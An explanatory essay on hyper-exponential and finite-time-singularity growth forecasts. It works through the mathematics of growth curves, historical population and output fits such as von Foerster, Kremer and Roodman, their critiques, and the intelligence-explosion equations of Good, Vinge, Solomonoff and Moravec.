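# Hyper-exponential growth forecasts and the economic case against them

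## Growth rates, logarithmic scales and what "hyper-exponential" means

Hyper-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises without limit, so that the quantity eventually overtakes anything growing at a steady rate. Some writers on the technological singularity, a supposed future period of extremely rapid technological change, forecast such growth for the world economy or for the abilities of AI systems. In the extreme case, the forecast curve reaches infinity on a definite date. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted such a curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and obtained a median date of 2047. Critics reply that economies do not work this way. Robin Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, traced growth to the supply of investment capital and the demand for it. Aghion, Jones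 and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggested that whatever is essential and hard to improve may hold back the rest of the economy. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argued that the idea of a singularity rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported. Some critics instead propose growth that is "linear in the logarithm", which on one reading means that each doubling of an input such as computing power adds only a fixed amount to the result.

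Much of this argument depends on which growth curve each side has in mind. Common terms, especially "exponential" and "explosive", obscure differences that simple mathematics makes clear.

### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic scales

The growth rate of a quantity A is its change per unit of time, A′, divided by its current size, or A′/A. An economy that produces 100 units and adds 3 in a year grows at 3%, and so does one that produces 1,000 units and adds 30.

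A quantity growing at a constant annual rate g doubles about every 0.69/g years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), which is 23 years at 3% and 35 years at 2%. According to Roodman's plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, or grew roughly 3.7% a year.

On a logarithmic vertical axis, equal distances represent equal ratios rather than the equal differences of an ordinary axis, so $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion are evenly spaced. The slope of a curve drawn this way is its growth rate, because the rate of change of the natural logarithm of a quantity A is A′/A. Exponential growth has a constant growth rate, so it appears as a straight line and is also called a "log-linear trend". The curve bends upward when the growth rate is rising and downward when it is falling.

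*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* applies this visual test to the logarithm of world population from year 0 to 1970 and finds a strong upward bend. The bend is good evidence that the growth rate rose over that period, but much weaker evidence about which rising curve the data followed, since several curves bend upward and diverge only later.

### The main growth curves

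The shape of a growth curve depends on how the yearly change A′ relates to the current size A. In linear growth the change is a fixed amount, A′ = k, so A = A₀ + kt, where A₀ is the starting value and t is the time elapsed. The graph is a straight line on ordinary axes, but on a logarithmic axis it rises more and more slowly, because the same yearly addition is a smaller share of the total each year.

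Exponential growth satisfies A′ = gA, which has the solution A = A₀·e^(gt). On ordinary axes the curve looks flat at first and then appears to take off, at a time that depends only on the graph's vertical scale. On a logarithmic vertical axis the curve becomes a straight line, so no year stands out.

In double exponential growth the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Call the growth rate r and let it rise at the constant rate b, so that r = g·e^(bt). Adding up the growth rate over time gives the logarithm of A, and hence

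A = A₀·exp[(g/b)·(e^(bt) − 1)].

On a logarithmic axis this curve bends upward, as plain exponential growth does on an ordinary axis. Runaway inflation provides real examples. *Finite-time singularity in the evolution of hyperinflation episodes* (2008) derives the formula from a feedback in which people expect prices to rise faster than they last did, and reports that Mizuno and colleagues had fitted it to prices or exchange rates in Germany in 1920–23, Hungary in 1945–46 and five other countries. If people instead expect prices to rise only as fast as they last did, the same equations give ordinary exponential inflation.

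Hyperbolic growth follows a power law, A′ = s·A^(1+B), with s and B both positive. The growth rate is s·A^B, so it rises with the size of the quantity, and B determines how strongly. At B = 1, doubling the quantity doubles its growth rate. Even with a logarithmic vertical axis, the curve bends upward until it is vertical. It becomes a straight line only when the horizontal axis is also logarithmic and shows the number of years left before the curve becomes vertical. Roodman plotted world output this way, counting time back from 2047, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appeared as small deviations from a straight line.

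Logistic growth adds a ceiling K to the exponential rule: A′ = kA·(1 − A/K). While A is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. As A nears the ceiling, growth slows toward zero. The curve is S-shaped on ordinary axes; on a logarithmic axis, it starts straight and then flattens. Some forecasters expect technology as a whole to follow this path.

Every curve in the table starts at 1 with an initial growth rate of 3% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10. In the double exponential row, the growth rate rises by 3% of its own value each year. In the hyperbolic row with B = 1, the growth rate initially rises just as fast.

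| Curve | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.30 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Logistic | 1.34 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Exponential | 1.35 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Double exponential | 1.42 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 10 | 156 |
| Hyperbolic, B = 0.55 | 1.39 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 7.1 | about 4,300 |
| Hyperbolic, B = 1 | 1.43 | 2.5 | 10 | infinite since year 33 | – |

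After ten years the steepest curve is only 6% above the exponential one, a gap that poor data could easily hide. The double exponential and the hyperbola with B = 1 are even closer to it. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* notes that growth in discrete steps looks the same as a hyperbola until the time left before the singularity is about one step long, then continues as a double exponential. The table also shows that a curve that reaches infinity in finite time can still be the lower one for a time. The hyperbola with B = 0.55 is below the double exponential at year 40 but almost thirty times as high by year 60.

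### How a curve reaches infinity at a finite date

That growth should reach infinity within a human lifetime sounds like a mistake in the algebra, but the derivation takes only a few lines. Start from A′ = s·A^(1+B) and write g for the growth rate at the beginning, so that g = s·A₀^B. Dividing both sides by A^(1+B) and integrating over time gives

A^(−B) = A₀^(−B) − sBt,

and dividing through by A₀^(−B) gives

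(A/A₀)^(−B) = 1 − B·g·t.

The right-hand side falls linearly and reaches zero at t = 1/(B·g). The left-hand side is a negative power of A, so it can approach zero only if A grows without bound. A therefore becomes infinite after 1/(B·g) years, and mathematicians call that date a finite-time singularity.

If output starts out growing at 3% a year, it becomes infinite after 33 years when B = 1 and after about 61 years when B = 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for world output. One standard error (0.05) either way gives 56 years at B = 0.6 or 67 years at B = 0.5. At B = 0, growth is exponential and output never becomes infinite. Any B above zero makes output infinite in finite time, though at B = 0.1 this takes 333 years.

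At B = 1, every doubling of A also doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 16.7 years, the second 8.3 and the third 4.2. Infinitely many doublings fit into 33.3 years, just as the series ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never adds up to more than 1. At B = 0.55, the first doubling takes 19 years and each later one takes 68% as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take 61 years. With exponential growth, every doubling takes 23 years, so the total time has no limit.

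On a hyperbolic path, the growth rate equals 1/(B × years remaining until output becomes infinite). At B = 1, it is 10% a year with a decade to go and 30% with a little over three years to go. Nearly all the growth comes at the end. On Roodman's extrapolated line, world output rises about sixtyfold from $500 trillion in 2037 to $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, and then about sixtyfold again in the next eleven months.

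Counting the simple formula's 61 years from 2019, the end of Roodman's data, would put infinity at about 2080, more than three decades after his median date. The formula only approximates his model, which includes random shocks, but most of the gap comes from the starting growth rate. To reach infinity in 28 years at B = 0.55, output would have to start out growing at about 6.5% a year, which is faster than the world economy has grown. Roodman reports the same mismatch, finding that growth after 1990 falls below what his model predicts from earlier history.

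### Hyper-exponential growth that stays finite

Within the power-law family there is no middle ground. B is either zero, which gives an exponential, or positive, which gives a singularity. It is tempting to conclude that whatever outpaces every exponential must reach infinity at some date. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the conclusion comes from the choice of equation. His counterexample, a form that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had favoured earlier, is

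A′ = A·log(A).

To solve the equation, let u be the natural logarithm of A. The rate of change of u is A′/A, which here equals log(A) = u. So u grows exponentially, u = u₀·e^t, and A = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential. The starting value A₀ must exceed 1 for its logarithm to be positive. The growth rate eventually exceeds any fixed level, but A is finite at every date.

The two cases differ in how the growth rate responds to size. Each tenfold increase in the quantity adds a fixed amount to the growth rate under A·log(A), but multiplies it by about 3.5 under a power law with B = 0.55.

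There is a general test for any rule of the form A′ = f(A), provided f stays positive all the way up. To climb by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), since the time needed is the distance divided by the speed. The time to climb from A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

There is a singularity at t* exactly when the integral is finite. For the power law, the integral equals 1/(B·g), as before. For exponential growth it grows like log(A), and for A·log(A) it grows like log(log(A)), which is extremely slow but also unbounded, so neither has a singularity. For f(A) = A·(log A)², the integral converges to 1/log(A₀), so there is a singularity. Ord therefore describes the range between exponential growth and growth to infinity in finite time as narrow, at least for equations in which feedback acts continuously.

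Not every singularity is hyperbolic. If A′ = e^A, the quantity A stays below any hyperbola with the same end date for almost the whole period, but it still reaches infinity on that date.

The test covers all values of A up to infinity, but data cover only a finite range. Two rules could agree at every level of output or ability observed so far but differ at higher levels, so that only one has a finite integral. Returns measured over a finite range can, as Ord says, make a singularity more or less plausible, but they cannot settle whether one would occur without an assumption about the form of the equation.

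### Fast growth, accelerating growth and growth to infinity

A forecast of a growth explosion may mean that growth will be fast, that it will keep speeding up, or that it will reach infinity. An argument against one of these claims may not refute another.

Economists usually use the word "explosive" to describe how fast output grows. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. By comparison, income per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) defines it as a year in which output exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level, which excludes rapid recovery from a disaster. If output grew by 30% every year forever, it would double every 2.6 years and multiply about 250 billion times in a century, but the growth would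 still be exponential. On a logarithmic scale it would be a steep straight line with no upward bend, and there would be no date at which output became infinite.

Growth can also accelerate while remaining slow. In Roodman's account, humanity's earliest economic doublings perhaps took millennia, and a doubling time of a thousand years means a growth rate of 0.07% a year. That rate could have doubled several times without anyone noticing. Accelerating growth also need not reach infinity in a finite time. Ord gives the example of an AI system whose measured ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, ability would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at all times. If the growth rate instead rises from, say, 3% to 30% and then levels off, growth has accelerated but is not hyper-exponential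 in the sense defined above.

*Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) distinguishes a permanent rise in the growth rate from a "Type I growth explosion", in which the rate climbs without limit over time, and from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. The later review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) considers an economy where machines can do all human work. Which of the first two outcomes occurs there depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year. If that number is fixed, output grows exponentially, and usually very fast. If it rises steadily, output grows hyper-exponentially.

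Other writers have been less careful. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out that the economist William Nordhaus, who devised empirical tests of the singularity hypothesis, did not distinguish a singularity in finite time from one infinitely far off. Anders Sandberg complains of the opposite error in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He says the word "singularity" has led people to assume that the forecast must involve a mathematical infinity, and so to dismiss it as unphysical, though few if any of the forecasters think infinite progress plausible. Statistical usage adds to the confusion, since *Path-Explosive Behaviour in Economic Time Series* (2026) counts growth at a roughly constant rate as "path-explosive".

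The stronger claims imply the weaker ones, but not the reverse. Growth that reaches infinity must speed up on the way, and growth that speeds up without limit must eventually pass 30% a year, or any other rate. A proof that output cannot be infinite therefore does not rule out 30% growth. But if output could never grow at 30% a year, hyper-exponential growth would be impossible too.

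## Forecasts drawn from long-run population and output

The best-known forecast of infinite growth concerned world population, and its date has now passed. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science* in November 1960. They calculated that world population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. MacEachern (2026) recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that newspapers and magazines around the world discussed the paper.

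Later forecasters used economic output instead of population and allowed for random shocks, but they still fitted a curve and read off the date of its singularity.

### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite for humans. People can communicate and so form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition copes better with hazards, so the growth rate should rise with the number of people. They made it proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k a constant to be estimated. This is the power law with B = 1/k, and its solution is

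N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

where t is the date, t₀ is doomsday and K is another constant.

They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. Since k is almost 1, the formula gives a population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀. Its typical error was about 7%. The paper also claimed that the date was stable. Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, repeats its calculation that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

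The table compares the formula with actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| Start of 2026 | about 205 | 8.3 |

For three decades there were more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall found that the hyperbola did better than conventional projections, which kept underestimating population growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Actual population fell behind the curve only around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*.

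The break appeared much earlier in growth rates. Between 1960 and 1974 population grew by about 2.1% a year, faster than the 1.7% the formula required. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by 1.7% a year, when the formula required 2.2%. Population was already far enough above the curve to stay there for years after it stopped accelerating. IBTimes UK puts peak growth at 2.3% in 1963, while Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, puts it at 2.1% in 1968 and adds that the rate has since halved.

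Von Foerster probably did not expect population to keep following the curve. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points out that the 1960 paper was partly tongue-in-cheek and discussed how society might limit its population. Von Foerster and his coauthors proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to slightly more than two children. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate by about half, and the world's birth rate has since fallen by more than that without any such mechanism. The failed forecast shows that the trend did not continue, but the 1960 paper's explanation for the earlier acceleration may still be correct.

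### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave an economic explanation for the acceleration. More people have more ideas, better ideas increase food production, and more food supports more people.

The model starts with food. Let p be the population and A the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land, output is

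Y = A·p^α,

where α is between 0 and 1, so twice as many people on the same land produce less than twice as much. Output per person is A·p^(α−1), which falls as the land fills up.

Kremer then followed Thomas Malthus in assuming that population grows when income per person is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Population therefore settles at the size that brings income back to the subsistence level, m:

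p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)).

If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, so doubling the level of technology allows eight times as many people to live on the same land, with no increase in income per person.

Ideas close the loop. Kremer assumed that each person is equally likely to invent something, however many others there are, and that everyone can use an invention without using it up. Technology then improves at a rate proportional to population, A′/A = c·p, where c measures how inventive people are. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

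p′/p = [c/(1−α)]·p.

The growth rate is proportional to population. This is the power law with B = 1, which gives the same hyperbola that von Foerster's group had found by fitting a curve.

Kremer tested the equation on population estimates from one million BCE to 1990. He found that the growth rate rose by roughly half a percentage point for each additional billion people. The constants in the 1960 paper imply almost the same figure, 0.55 points.

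He also looked at regions that had developed in isolation. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest. By 1500 Eurasia and Africa had by far the highest population density, the Americas came next, and Australia and Tasmania were far behind. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. This evidence does not depend on fitting a curve to data over time, but the sample is only five regions, and they differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

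The assumption that people are equally inventive is crude. Ancient Greece, Song China and Renaissance Italy produced far more inventions than their share of the world's population would suggest, while some much larger populations produced few. These differences matter little if the world's average inventiveness changes slowly, because the model describes only the world total. A sudden rise in the average would be a bigger problem, and one may have occurred when organised science began.

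### Later fits: 2052 and 2047

Four decades after the doomsday paper, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette published *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001). They fitted power laws to United Nations population figures from year 0 to 1998, the economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output for the same period, and stock-market indices, including a version of the Dow Jones extended back to 1790.

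Fitting a simple power law gave a singularity date of 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P index. The population date was more than fifty years later than von Foerster's, although both fits covered roughly the same two thousand years. The exponent B was also different, at about 0.5 instead of 1. Johansen and Sornette explained that when the date and the exponent are both free to vary, many combinations fit almost equally well. A later singularity with a smaller B can look much like an earlier one with a larger B over the years covered by the data.

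To narrow the range, they added swings around the trend that become shorter as the singularity approaches. This gave 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and the economic series, but the additional parameters also made it easier to fit noise. The shared date also comes from curves of different shapes, because for output and share prices they had applied the power law to the logarithm of the quantity, which implies a much steeper final rise than a hyperbola.

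Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already peaked, about eighty years before the date they forecast for a singularity. In their view, a singularity marks an abrupt change of regime rather than an infinite population, and the slowdown could mean that the change had begun. This reading makes the forecast hard to refute, since continued acceleration and a slowdown would both support it.

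Roodman chose output over population because he considered it a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. The choice makes little difference before 1800, when most people lived close to subsistence and output rose mainly because population did. His series begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices (4 million people at $400 each) and ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion.

Earlier fits treated deviations from the curve as errors around a fixed path. In Roodman's model, random shocks disturb the growth process itself. For example, a plague that reduces output also reduces later growth, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. After estimating B at about 0.55, he ran the model 10,000 times from 10,000 BCE and another 10,000 times from 2019.

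The runs varied widely. Of twenty that he plotted from 10,000 BCE, one had exploded to infinity by 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE. The median explosion for that starting date was in 1527, so actual history has been slow by the model's standards. For runs starting in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of sixteen years either way, and the chance in the model of never exploding was 1 in 10^69.

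That tiny probability holds only if the model is correct, and Roodman's own test counts against the model. He fitted the model to the data up to a given date and checked how unusual the next observation was. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high. The four values since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low surprises would be mixed at random. The range of sixteen years does not account for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong, which is probably the larger uncertainty.

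### Ancient data and the shape of the curve

All these fits rely on later estimates of population, because nobody recorded the figures at the time. Many researchers use the historical estimates of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whom Open Philanthropy quotes as saying that they only occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

Whether population growth appears to have accelerated before the 1600s can depend on one uncertain number, the population in year 0. If 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE and 600 million in the early 1600s, Johansen and Sornette's estimate of about 300 million in year 0 implies that population doubled roughly every 1,600 years both before and after that date, which is exponential growth. Kremer's figure of 170 million implies that it doubled about every 1,850 years before year 0 and every 900 years after, so the growth rate roughly doubled.

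Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made the fullest case against a smooth hyperbola in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He examined the claim that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy for most of history (B = 1). Using only population data up to 1700, he estimated B at between about −0.2 and 0.5. A value of zero, which corresponds to exponential growth, is well inside that range. However, he considered the data too poor for this result to settle much.

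Garfinkel doubted that Kremer's regression showed anything more than that population growth had sped up. Almost any accelerating curve would produce a correlation between population size and growth rate, because growth was slow when there were few people and fast when there were many. Radiocarbon dates, which archaeologists use as a rough guide to ancient population, suggest that farming brought separate surges in different regions. The spread of maize and potatoes from the Americas, which could happen only once, may also account for much of the rise in world population after 1500.

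Roodman replied that B = 1 was the wrong target, since any B above zero, including his own lower estimate, produces a singularity. He also defended Kremer's regression, noting that Kremer had checked whether the regression's errors looked like independent noise. A badly chosen curve would tend to miss in the same direction for long stretches.

The reply addresses the case against B = 1 but not Garfinkel's finding that the range for B extends below zero. An exponential fits the data from before 1700 as well as a mild hyperbola does, so most of the evidence that B is positive comes from the surge around the industrial revolution. It is unclear whether that surge was part of a long trend or a break from it.

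Birchenall's retrospective adds a case that counts against the hyperbola. Someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated from the growth of the Neolithic period, when farming began, would have expected today's population by the year 1000, but growth slowed. Charlemagne's supposed success with the doomsday formula depends on starting the data at year 0, after that slowdown.

### Hanson's exponential eras

If the growth rate jumped at a few moments and was otherwise steady, a series of exponentials should fit the data better than a hyperbola. Hanson (2000) tested this idea in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, using estimates of world output going back two million years. In his best-known fit, output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. This fit followed the data more closely than a hyperbola did.

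A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of 11% a year, which the world economy has never reached. The figure is partly a forecast, because industry in Hanson's model complements farming rather than simply replacing it, so total output approaches the industrial growth rate only gradually.

The closer fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model with more adjustable numbers will usually follow the data more closely even if it is no nearer the truth. A hyperbola has three such numbers, while three exponentials have at least six, a starting level and a rate for each, before counting any that govern the transitions. Roodman objected that Hanson had not specified how the errors should behave, so there was no strict way to say which model the data supported. But he accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes. The industrial revolution was unlikely under his own model, which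 suggests the same.

Historians can point to many changes that might explain a jump in growth. Garfinkel listed the shift from muscle and wood to fossil fuels, the spread of education, new financial and political institutions, and organised research. A long list does not make a sudden jump more likely, because independent changes would have come at different times and raised growth gradually. For a jump, the changes must be connected, as they are in the economist Robert Allen's account of England. In his account, expanding trade raised wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and industry then paid for further invention.

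Growth could accelerate again under Hanson's account of economic eras. Farming output grew about 250 times as fast as hunting output, and industrial output about 140 times as fast as farming output. After a similar jump from industry, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson regarded this pattern as weak evidence that a new era might begin within a century.

The pattern could lead to a singularity. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each era, so each era contained about the same number of doublings. If each new era had that many doublings but grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, it would last less than a hundredth as long. Infinitely many eras would then fit into a finite time, although growth within each would be exponential. But two jumps are a weak basis for extrapolation, and Roodman thought it quite possible that all such episodes are in the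 past.

The steady growth of recent decades is hard to interpret. If accelerations arrive after a certain number of doublings of the economy, rather than a certain number of years, then fifty years without one today is stronger evidence than a thousand such years in prehistory, because the economy now doubles in decades. On that view, the recent lack of acceleration is substantial evidence against another burst soon. Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, but we can't infer from this how long the current slowdown will last.

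### How the demographic transition broke the loop

The time world population took to double shrank until about 1970 and then stopped shrinking. The population took 123 years to grow from 1 billion to 2 billion, 47 years to reach 4 billion in 1974, and 48 more to reach 8 billion in 2022. If growth had followed a hyperbola with B = 1, the last doubling would have taken about half as long as the one before.

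The demographic transition, the change from high death and birth rates to low ones as countries develop, first sped up population growth and then slowed it. Better health care, sanitation and nutrition reduced deaths first. Birth rates then fell as people became richer, moved to cities and stayed longer in school, and as contraception became easier to obtain. The United Nations now expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

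In Kremer's loop, higher output leads to a larger population. This link held while families were poor, because extra food meant more surviving children. It broke above a certain income, when further gains went into higher living standards and families became smaller. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which population growth rises with income at first and later falls.

In his equation for ideas, technology grows at the rate c·p, so if population p stops growing, technology grows at a constant rate. Progress is then exponential and no longer hyperbolic. Even exponential progress assumes that ideas do not become harder to find.

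In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, Alexander (2019) argues that AI could restore the feedback loop between wealth and research. Industrial machinery partly made up for slower population growth, but societies could not turn extra wealth into researchers as readily as they had once turned food into people. If AI systems could do research, societies could use their wealth to add researchers.

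A small change to Kremer's model shows how this would work. Let M be the number of machines, and suppose that they do all the work, including research, and need no scarce land. Output is Y = A·M. If a share s of output goes into building machines at a fixed cost of one unit each, and machines have ideas as people did, then

M′ = s·A·M and A′ = c·A·M.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives A′/M′ = c/s, so each new machine comes with a fixed improvement in technology. Once both have grown far beyond their starting values, A is about (c/s)·M and the first equation becomes M′ = c·M², which gives Kremer's hyperbola with machines in place of people. Output is proportional to M², so its growth rate rises with the square root of output, which means B = 0.5. This value follows from the model's simple assumptions, and it is close to Roodman's 0.55 by coincidence.

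Roodman's account for Open Philanthropy describes the same feedback in larger steps. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. When all four inputs double, output quadruples, because the doubled technology makes the other inputs twice as productive. The economy can then invest four times as much, which triples every input and multiplies output by nine, to 36. When Roodman added a natural resource that production used up, a similar explosion ended in collapse.

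The feedback loop is complete only if the machines do the research as well as the production. If a fixed number of people did all the research, technology would improve at a constant rate. The number of machines would then grow at the rate s·A, which itself rises exponentially, so growth would be double exponential, with no singularity. If technology did not improve at all, the number of machines would grow only exponentially. History cannot show which of these cases would apply, because people did the inventing throughout the period the forecasters studied.

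## Forecasts drawn from machines that speed up research

Other forecasters reached similar curves without using data on ancient populations. They imagined machines that can research how to build better computers, which in turn speed up the research. Their equations differ mainly in how much computing power they assume each addition to knowledge brings, and this assumption determines whether growth is exponential, is double exponential or reaches infinity at a finite date.

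### Good and Vinge: the argument without equations

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

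Good's argument implies that machine ability will rise, but not how fast. Suppose each machine takes a year to design its successor. If every successor is 10% better than its designer, ability grows exponentially. If the improvements halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, ability levels off about 21% above where it began. Both cases fit Good's premises, since every machine designs a better one. For ability to become infinite in finite time, a further condition is needed, for example that successors also work faster. If each were 10% better and took 10% less time than its designer, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years.

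In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected superhuman intelligence to create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this with the arrival of human thought. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests changes in the real world, while people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. In his view, machines that ran these mental simulations even faster would bring a similar jump.

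Vinge called the process an "exponential runaway", but he gave no equation, and his description does not fit an exponential. An exponential has a constant growth rate, but the rate rises if each generation brings the same percentage improvement in less time than the one before. He based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, not on this feedback, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

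### Solomonoff's growing community of computer scientists

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, had put the feedback into equations eight years before Vinge's essay. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, treated human-level machines as additional computer scientists. Let c be the size of the computer science community, with the human community counting as 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. R is yearly spending on machines, in units such that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at starting prices. Then

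c′ = R·x and (ln x)′ = A·c.

In the first equation, a fixed budget adds more machine scientists each year as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster when more scientists work on it. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone doubled computing power per dollar every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. A community twice as large would take two years per doubling.

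The two equations reduce to one. The second can be written as x′ = A·c·x. Multiplying by R and replacing R·x with c′ gives R·x′ = A·c·c′. Integrating from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives R·x = R + A(c² − 1)/2, and therefore

c′ = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

When c is large, c′ is close to (A/2)·c², which is the power law with B = 1. The community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. The time this takes is the integral of 1/[R + A(c² − 1)/2] from c = 1 to infinity. Write a for A/2 and b for R − A/2. When b is positive, the integral equals

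T = arctan(√(b/a))/√(ab).

When b is negative, |b| replaces b and the inverse hyperbolic tangent replaces the arctangent. The resulting times are slightly shorter than those Solomonoff published and Sandberg's survey repeated.

| Spending R | Years to infinity, as published | Years to infinity, by direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

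Spending has little effect on the forecast date of infinity. A budget one hundredth the size delays it by only 17 years. At low budgets, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years. That is roughly how long computing takes to become ten times cheaper at its original rate, so a poorer project can make up for the cut by waiting for prices to fall.

To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his rough equivalent of the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. At the existing rate of improvement, that price would fall about a thousandfold in forty years, to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 would then make R = 0.1 and put the infinity point around 2036. This date accounts only for hardware. Solomonoff also thought the field needed a general theory of problem solving,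 which might arrive 1 to 50 years after he wrote.

He expected growth of at least a hundredfold in the eleven years, but not an infinite community. Infinities in science, he wrote, usually indicate that the equations are no longer valid. He considered the continued fall in computing costs the critical assumption. Past declines had depended on replacing vacuum tubes with transistors and then with integrated circuits, and he admitted that confidence in undiscovered technologies was a matter of faith.

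Solomonoff also assumed that twice as many scientists make prices fall twice as fast. This assumption matters just as much, and he offered no measurements for it. In an afterthought he suggested that it was too cautious, because the parts of a large machine could share everything they knew, while human scientists communicate mainly through speech. A machine n times as large might therefore be far more than n times as productive.

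### Moravec's equations for knowledge and speed

The roboticist Hans Moravec simplified the problem further. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used only two quantities, world knowledge W and computer speed V, and chose units that removed all constants. He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed:

V = e^W.

He was thinking of independent innovations. A better algorithm might halve the computation a task needs, a better computer design might get twice the computation from the same circuits, and a better manufacturing process might fit twice the circuits into the same space. Together, the three make the computer eight times as effective.

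If only people add to knowledge, and they do so at a steady pace, then W′ = 1 and V = e^t. This is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If only computers add to knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then W′ = V. Since V = e^W, the growth rate of V is W′, so

V′ = V·W′ = V².

This is again the power law with B = 1. Its solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and increases toward a singularity at zero.

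Moravec thought it most realistic for people to keep working while computers gradually overtook them. In that case W′ = 1 + V, which gives

V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1).

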